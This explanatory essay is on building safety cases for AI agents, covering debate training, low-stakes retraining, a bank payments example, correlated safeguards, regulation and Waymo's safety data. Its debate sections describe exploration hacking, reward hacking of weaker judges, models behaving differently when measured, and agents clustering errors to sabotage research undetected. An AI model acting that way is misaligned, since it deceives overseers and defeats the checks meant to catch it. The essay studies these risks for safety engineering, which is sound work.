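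The developer can measure whether rewards have stopped rising. But they may have stopped because of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, it might never use a counterargument that would teach the judges to spot its errors. The sketch therefore needs an exploration guarantee, evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards.

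To find out whether a model could have earned much more reward, Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing it with the best of many attempts by a trusted model, or training one debater further while the other stays fixed. They say nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap. One advantage of the approach is that researchers don't have to define or detect scheming.

The rules of the game hold by construction, while convergence and exploration are premises that rest on measurement. Exploration is unusually hard to measure because the model might behave differently if it detected the measurement, a difficulty shared with behavioural premises.

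Attempts to train debaters have had mixed results. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models with one to eight billion weights to play the prover-estimator game about long reading passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and provers often produced subclaims that were barely related to the main claim. Guan and Hou conclude that training may not find an equilibrium even if the incentives favour it, though they don't consider the theory refuted. The smallest prover received at most 20 updates and hardly changed, so the study is weak evidence about how better models would perform after longer training.

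Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had more success with a simpler game. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems and, in a second role, criticized the solutions in front of a weaker AI judge. Without the critic, the model learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. Adding the critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

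This worked only because the researchers limited the critic's comments to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it.

Making the debaters opponents may also be a problem. Most theory assumes debaters know what will convince the judge, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from verdicts. The paper proves that for some problems, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes.

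### Whether an equilibrium means few errors

The second claim has the strongest theorem. Let H be the average reward of an honest Alice with stable arguments, and let γ be the share of questions that the trained Alice gets wrong. The proof compares what she earns with what she could earn by being honest:

- An honest Alice would earn at least (1 − 2ε)H, allowing for a few questions on which the premises fail.
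- Against the best Bob, the trained Alice earns at most (1 − γ)H + εH. Near equilibrium, Bob may fall short of his best by another εH.
- Near equilibrium, switching to honesty would gain her at most εH.

Together these give (1 − 2ε)H ≤ (1 − γ)H + 3εH, so γ is at most 5ε. If ε is 0.1%, the agent is wrong on at most 0.5% of questions.

Even this part of the case has needed repair. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the main theorem in an earlier version had an error caused by the definition of stability. Three of them found and fixed it.

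The theorem assumes that Alice can answer every subclaim and that her arguments are stable. Both assumptions rest on measurement. Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank. According to UK AISI's list, most real arguments contain at least one unstable point. For example, a debater may begin by restating the question, and if the restatement is wrong, all the evidence that follows is useless.

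"Correct" in the theorem also means correct according to human judgment. To connect that judgment with the truth, Buhl and colleagues imagine a procedure, too long to carry out, that explores every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each end point. Debate approximates this procedure with much less work, but the procedure itself could be wrong. Some knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are promising, may be impossible to defend step by step. A debater might also use a word in two senses in different branches, and a judge who sees only one branch wouldn't notice.

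Random errors by judges should average out over training, but a debater can learn to exploit systematic ones. The safety case therefore has to assume that people judge well, and recent trials only partly support that assumption.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical topic. Reading an AI debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Talking with a single AI that argued for one side did not improve it. The gain is encouraging, but guessing would give 50%, and the sketch needs judges without large systematic errors.

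In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories. They rewrote one side's speeches with devices such as jargon, padding or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), averaged over debates where it was right and debates where it was wrong. They kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less, but training would also select for whatever sways the judge.

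The sketch uses an AI model to imitate the human judges, which adds another premise that rests on measurement. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. The accuracy of another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85% to 79% with debate, though this drop could be due to chance.

In ordinary online learning, a good learner can keep the effect of k wrong labels to only slightly more than k additional mistakes when k is large. Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong verdicts do much more damage in some debate problems. With a perfect judge, the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes on these problems, but with k wrong verdicts, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to d × k. For d = 10 and k = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. The theorem concerns specially constructed problems, so how common this is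 in real debates still has to be measured.

### Retraining in a low-stakes setting

An agent that seemed honest in training might behave differently in use, because the questions change or because it was only pretending. In the sketch, the developer therefore keeps training the agent while it is in use, evaluating every action through debate and regularly updating the agent with the results.

This relies on an argument that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021) for settings where a few bad decisions do little harm. Let D be the most that one decision can cost, k the delay before retraining, counted in decisions, and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training objective, the goal is to keep the total shortfall compared with an aligned system within a constant multiple of

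D × k × √T

The product D × k is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it. The square root comes from a regret bound and means the average shortfall per decision falls over time.

Suppose the bank retrains its payments agent after every ten payments and gives it only payments where a mistake costs at most $100. If the constant is 1, the shortfall over a million payments is at most $100 × 10 × 1,000, or $1 million, which is $1 per payment. Over four million payments it is at most $2 million, or 50 cents per payment. If the bank retrains only after every 1,000 payments, the bound for the first million is useless because it is $100 million, the most the bank could lose if every payment went wrong.

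Debate isn't a perfect objective, so Buhl and colleagues add a term for the share of errors it leaves, ε′. The extra shortfall is proportional to D × ε′ × T. At ε′ = 0.5%, it is $500,000 after the first million payments and $2 million after four million, when it equals the other term. From then on it is the larger term, because it grows in proportion to T. More retraining with the same objective can't remove it.

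The retraining delay holds by construction if software enforces it. The regret bound is proved only for convex losses, where training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution, and neural networks don't have convex losses. Christiano argues that a similar bound is still reasonable, because difficulties in training should hold back an aligned model about as much as an unaligned one. This is plausible, but it makes the third claim depend on a premise about training that has to be measured. Christiano also warns that low stakes don't rule out disaster, since things could deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that people don't understand.

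### Whether the company can tolerate the errors

For the fourth claim, the developer has to show that sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can get away with. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible. They also send each finished paper through several debates and use it only if it passes them all.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions in each run, 0.1% of them are bad, and successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions in one run. The average run has ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in a run is less than one in a billion billion. But an agent that makes 50 errors in one run out of five and none in the others has the same average, and its sabotage succeeds 20% of the time. UK AISI's alignment team notes that guarantees of this kind have this weakness because an advanced model might control which cases fail. To limit the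 chance of sabotage to one in 1,000 without assuming independence, a developer would need an error rate of 0.0005%, which is 200 times lower.

Retraining should make such clustering harder, but the agent's most useful errors would be those the judge can't recognize. The number of bad actions needed is also uncertain. It depends partly on what the company's researchers would notice, which is a behavioural premise, and it could fall as retraining makes the agent more capable. The agent might also write a paper that is true but misleading.

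The secure setting combines all three kinds of premise. Disconnecting the datacentre and resetting it can hold by construction, but somebody has to measure whether the isolation works, because it can fail. In Anthropic's security tests, a setup error gave Claude models access to the open internet. Staff also have to follow the procedure, which is a behavioural premise. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular checks by outsiders.

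### When one decision is enough

If a single decision can do unlimited harm, D has no upper limit and neither does the low-stakes bound. Retraining also comes too late to prevent the harm. If one bad action is enough for sabotage, an agent that takes 10,000 actions, with an independent 0.1% chance of error on each, has a more than 99.99% chance of committing sabotage in a single run. The third and fourth claims both fail, even if the first two are true.

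Buhl and colleagues suggest some ways to extend the argument to such settings. One is to have the agent propose many actions and to train it on these proposals before it carries any out. They are far from confident that this will work. Even for the low-stakes setting, they conclude that current techniques do not support a strong argument.

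## Joining proved and measured premises in a safety case

The payments agent is an easier case than the research agent in the debate sketch, because the bank has a theorem, a test or at least last year's records for most of what it wants to claim. It still has to join these into one argument.

### Building the argument

Safety engineers begin with the ways a system could do harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes a standard method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers take each function of a system and work through prompts such as "omission", "commission", "too much" and "other than". For the payments agent, these suggest a payment that is never sent, one that nobody asked for, one that is too large and one that goes to the wrong account. The bank records each hazard in a hazard log, along with what it is doing about it.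 Some risk will remain, and Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner has to decide whether to accept it or pay to reduce it further.

The bank then builds the case from the top down:

1. State the main claim, with a number and a setting.
2. Split it into smaller claims that together imply it.
3. If a theorem proves one of these, attach the theorem and list its premises as claims of their own.
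4. Give every premise an owner, some evidence and a sign that would show it has failed.

Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, which makes a missing branch easier to notice. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one such notation, Goal Structuring Notation.

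### The payments case

The bank's main claim might be that, among payments of up to $10,000, at most 60 wrong ones a year get through on average. A payment is wrong if the customer would not have wanted it. The bank splits the total by cause into ordinary errors, fraud and interaction with rival banks' agents:

wrong payments = N × e × m + A × s + q × D

N is one million payments, e is the agent's error rate on ordinary ones (at most 1 in 10,000), and m is the share of those errors that staff miss. The bank assumes m is 30%, so 30 of the 100 errors get through. A is the number of attempted frauds (2,000), and s is the share that succeed despite all the bank's checks (1%), which adds 20 wrong payments. q is the yearly chance of a panic in which the banks' agents react to one another (1 in 20), and D is the number of wrong payments it would cause (100), which adds 5 on average. The total is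 55 wrong payments, or at most $550,000.

Of these numbers, only e has a theorem behind it, the zero-failure bound for the bank's 30,000 test payments. The $10,000 limit holds by construction. The other numbers are assumptions about what people and rival agents will do. Each premise goes into the case as a claim of its own:

| Premise | Kind | Owner | Evidence | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
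| The test payments were a random sample of last year's | By construction | Testing team | Sampling code and its log | An auditor can't reproduce the sample |
| Next year's payments resemble last year's | Measured | Data team | Checks on fresh random samples | Eight or more ordinary errors in a week |
| Staff stop 70% of ordinary errors | Behavioural | Head of payments | Planted errors | Staff catch fewer than 60% of planted errors |
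| Fraudsters try at most 2,000 times and 1% succeed | Behavioural | Fraud team | Last year's frauds, attacks by hired testers | Two thefts by the same new method |
| A panic has a 1-in-20 chance and causes 100 wrong payments | Behavioural | Chief risk officer | Joint exercises with other banks | The agent's payments start to follow rivals' payments |

If the bank is 95% sure of each premise, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong could be as high as 25%. To be 95% sure of all five, it would need to be 99% sure of each, unless it can show that they tend to fail together.

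A tighter bound on ordinary errors would not help much. If the bank tested 60,000 payments without an error, the bound would halve and the total would fall from 55 to 40. But if fraudsters discovered a method that works half the time, fraud would cause 1,000 wrong payments instead of 20, and the total would be 1,035. Even if the bank gives this only a 10% chance, the expected number of wrong payments from fraud becomes 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1,000, or 118, which is almost four times the bound on ordinary errors. The bank would do better to spend its money on finding such methods before fraudsters do.

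The catch rate can mislead even if the bank measures it carefully. Multiplying e by m is correct only if staff are as good at catching the errors the agent tends to make as they are at catching others. In general, taking averages over all payments,

average of (e × m) = (average e) × (average m) + covariance of e and m

The covariance is positive if staff miss more errors on the kinds of payment that the agent is more likely to get wrong. Suppose 10,000 of the million invoices are bad scans, and the agent gets 50 of these and 50 of the rest wrong. Staff miss 90% of the errors on bad scans and 30% of the others. If the bank plants errors in randomly chosen payments, only 1% of them land on bad scans, so it measures a miss rate of about 31% and expects 31 of the agent's 100 errors to get through. In fact, 50 × 0.9 + 50 × 0.3 = 60 get through. To avoid this underestimate, the bank should plant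 errors in the kinds of invoice that the agent gets wrong.

### Contracts between components

The bank may also want to split the case by component, for example into programs that read invoices, look up accounts and send money. Assume-guarantee reasoning gives each component a contract: if its inputs satisfy an assumption, its outputs satisfy a guarantee. The contracts fit together if each guarantee implies the next component's assumption. Here, the invoice reader guarantees the right supplier, the lookup program assumes the right supplier and guarantees the right account, and the payment program assumes the right account.

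Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, apply this to agents built on language models, where a guarantee holds only with some probability. Write G₁, G₂ and G₃ for the events that the three guarantees hold. Then

P(all hold) = P(G₁) × P(G₂ given G₁) × P(G₃ given G₁ and G₂)

This is exact and doesn't assume independence. If the bank knows only how often each guarantee holds separately, the chance that all three hold is at least P(G₁) + P(G₂) + P(G₃) − 2, because at worst the failures never overlap. With each guarantee at 99.99%, up to 300 payments a year could go wrong instead of 100. To keep the total at 100, each component must fail at most a third as often as the single agent.

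Bensalem and colleagues argue that an agent needs at least three layers of checks because the necessary information arrives at different times. In their example, a care-home robot has to visit three rooms and bring water if a resident needs it. Before the robot observes anything, the first layer rejects a plan that leaves out the water. The second blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way. The third stops the robot when somebody steps into the corridor. The argument is convincing for a robot, and something similar applies to the bank. Checking an instruction when it arrives can't establish that the supplier's account will still be open when the money leaves.

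The probabilities are hard to measure because each step an agent takes depends on its earlier ones, so the steps are not independent draws. An ordinary contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. Bensalem and colleagues want contracts whose guarantees weaken gradually instead, but this requires measuring how far the inputs are from satisfying the assumption, and nobody has a suitable measure for language.

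Software can help keep track of these claims. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao stores each claim in a machine-readable form, with the test result, the conditions it applies to and a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact model. If a claim that the release depends on fails, the software blocks the release.

The rules for combining claims still need checking. In one of Zhao's examples, two models vote, and their accuracies under attack are 0.8 and 0.6. A rule that Zhao calls conservative gives the pair the lower accuracy, 0.6. But the two models might both be right on only 40% of inputs and disagree on the other 60%, where the vote is tied, so the guaranteed accuracy is 0.4.

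### Backups that fail together

When safeguards back each other up, harm occurs only if all of them fail. Suppose a fraudulent invoice has to get past three filters that each miss 1% of frauds. Multiplying the rates gives one miss in a million, but this treats the misses as independent, an assumption Butler and Finelli warned about.

Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, works out what can be claimed without independence. The filters can't all miss a fraud more often than the best one does, so 1% is always a valid bound. A better bound is available if the bank can limit the common causes of failure. Let γ be an upper limit on the probability of an event that might disable every filter, and suppose the misses are independent when that event doesn't happen, with rates ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃. Then

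P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × ε₃

The first term allows for all the filters failing whenever the event happens, and the second covers the remaining cases. If γ is 0.1%, the bound is just over 0.1%, which is a thousand times the figure for independent filters. Adding more filters can't bring the bound below γ.

Partial overlap between the filters' misses also lets more fraud through. If two filters each miss 1% of frauds and the correlation between their misses is 0.3, about 0.31% of frauds get past both, compared with 0.01% if the misses were independent.

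McDermid and colleagues distinguish common-cause failures, in which one event such as a flood disables several systems, from common-mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way, perhaps because they share a software design. They are sceptical of safety arguments that rely on one AI's assessment of another, because models trained on the same data will probably share limitations.

The bank's supplier file is a likely common cause of failure. If it contains a false account number, a second model and the staff will both approve the agent's payment because they check it against the same file. Phoning the supplier would help only if the phone number comes from somewhere else.

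When every component has to work, correlated failures instead reduce the total number of errors. If the three programs for reading, looking up and sending always fail on the same payments, 100 payments go wrong instead of 300. Using one model for all three could therefore help, but using that model again as a backup would add little protection.

### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without most of the method. They mainly object that AI safety cases usually start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one step. They want safety cases to begin before training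 and continue until the system is retired. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company uses a safety case only to approve what it had already decided to do.

McDermid and colleagues describe the split as one between upstream and downstream safety. Upstream work covers what a model can do in general, such as help someone make a weapon. Downstream work covers a particular use, because the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory. They note that attacks on AI models often have success rates in the tens of percent, while other industries may aim for one unsafe failure in a million hours. Whether that gap matters depends on what the model is used for, which upstream tests largely leave out.

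AI researchers have good reasons for some of what they do. A general-purpose model has no single context of use, and help with weapons is dangerous in almost any context. Developers also release new models much faster than aircraft makers release new engines. Feakins and colleagues accept that formal methods will probably struggle with general-purpose networks, and that Buhl and colleagues discuss the whole life of a system, though only briefly. The debate sketch also partly answers the main objection from Feakins and colleagues, because its central evidence is about training.

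Some AI safety researchers doubt the value of safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Ryan Greenblatt wants developers to concentrate on gathering evidence, because he thinks writing safety cases is bad for their reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence gathered during development.

The two kinds of work seem to depend on each other, because the bank can't inspect how its supplier trained the model and the supplier can't list the bank's hazards. McDermid and colleagues propose a modular safety case, with separate arguments for the general-purpose model, any version adapted to a specific purpose, the complete system and the ethics of using it. For this to work, the supplier would have to tell the bank how its model tends to fail, not just how well it scored.

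### What frameworks and laws require

According to McDermid and colleagues, 16 large developers agreed to publish safety frameworks after government summits on AI safety in Britain and South Korea. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in theirs. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework called for a safety case for some dangerous capabilities, showing that incidents would stay below a set number. McDermid and colleagues point out that for the worst harms, any number above zero is too many. They suggest counting each time a safeguard is triggered as an incident, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm.

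Developers wrote these frameworks themselves. The main laws on frontier models require parts of a safety case, but not the whole argument. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary EU code of practice adds something close to a safety case, a report in which developers justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

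*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators expect too much from tests. A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 km/h will also protect them at lower speeds, because physics links the test to the other cases. Deep learning has no theory that links test results to untested cases in this way. In the paper's example, a regulator tests whether a talking toy refuses dangerous requests. If all the dangerous requests on the test happen to contain the word "help", the toy can pass by refusing every request with that word, and still explain how to build a bomb when a child asks without using it.

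Stanovsky and colleagues raise a good objection to hand-written tests, but they go too far in concluding that no benchmark of any size can predict future behaviour. A large random sample of real requests supports a bound on the error rate, without any causal theory, as long as requests keep coming from the same source. Stanovsky and colleagues also recommend human approval for high-risk uses, and regulators would then need to measure the catch rate as well.

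### Driverless cars

Nobody can prove that a driverless car will avoid crashes in real traffic, but companies can count the crashes. In the United States, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the zero-failure rule to calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

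If the fleet does cause some deaths, it needs far more miles. Let λ₀ be the death rate for human drivers and λ the rate for the fleet. To have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the fleet is safer, it has to drive about

λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

miles, where 1.645 comes from the confidence level and 0.842 from the 80% chance. For a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers, this is 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't establish safety by test-driving alone before they release the cars.

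By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271 million miles with no human driver. At the 2013 national rate, about three people would have died over that distance, which is too few for a useful comparison, and Waymo doesn't attempt one. Injuries are much more common. Waymo's figures imply that its cars had about 183 crashes with an injury, and that human drivers would have had about 1,024 over the same distance, so Waymo had 82% fewer. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the figures are 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a reduction of 95%. Allowing for chance, the true average behind a count of 3 could be as high as 9, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

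The comparison group is all human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. It includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. The evidence that Waymo prevents injuries on these streets is therefore strong, even though the company produces much of it. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The figures also combine many software versions and exclude freeways, where Waymo has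 driven much less.

A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineers' mailing list, raises a different objection to Kalra and Paddock's calculation, which treats a car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. Engineers take many precautions before building a driverless car, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence they already had.

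Suppose design reviews and simulations make engineers 90% sure that a fleet causes one death per billion miles, with a 10% chance that it is no better than human drivers. The safer fleet would have a 76% chance of driving 271 million miles without a death, and the other would have a 5% chance. If nobody dies over that distance, the engineers can be 99% sure that they have the safer fleet. The miles contribute more to this result than the initial 90% does, but the rest of the safety case has to support that 90%.

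### When a premise fails

In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways. State officials had found that three cars drove into closed construction zones on separate occasions and that another tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Waymo issued two recalls within days (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One covered closed freeway lanes. The other covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

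The ban doesn't contradict Waymo's crash figures, which cover only surface streets. Including freeways would not have revealed the closed-lane problem in the crash rate, because Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from it. A bank or a car company therefore needs signs of failure that appear before anyone gets hurt, such as a car in a closed lane. There was an earlier sign in June, when *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that cars had driven past closed ramps into construction sites.

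Repairing a system adds a premise to its safety case, namely that the repair worked. In 2025 Waymo changed its software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that a year later the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the change had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator did so because most of the reported incidents happened after the date when Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo was also driving more miles by then, so the count shows that the problem continued but not whether the rate went up or down.

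The bank can choose its alarms in advance. At 100 ordinary errors a year, it should expect about two a week. If it finds out about every error and stops the agent whenever there are eight or more in a week, it will get a false alarm about once every 20 years. If the error rate rises tenfold, the alarm will almost certainly go off in the first week. But if the rate only doubles, the alarm will take about five months on average, because eight errors in a week would still be unusual. To catch slow changes, the bank should also track the total over several months.

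The bank can restrict the agent without shutting it down, just as California banned the cars only from freeways. After two thefts by the same new method, the bank could limit the agent to accounts that the customer has paid before. If staff start to miss more of the planted errors, it could lower the $10,000 limit until they improve. A complete shutdown would leave staff with about 2,700 payments a day. If one person can process 100 a day, the bank would need 27 people at short notice, and it should practise the switch before relying on it.

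Before restarting the agent, the bank needs new evidence for the premise that failed. If it has changed the model, the old test no longer applies, and the bank has to check another 30,000 payments before it can claim the same error rate.
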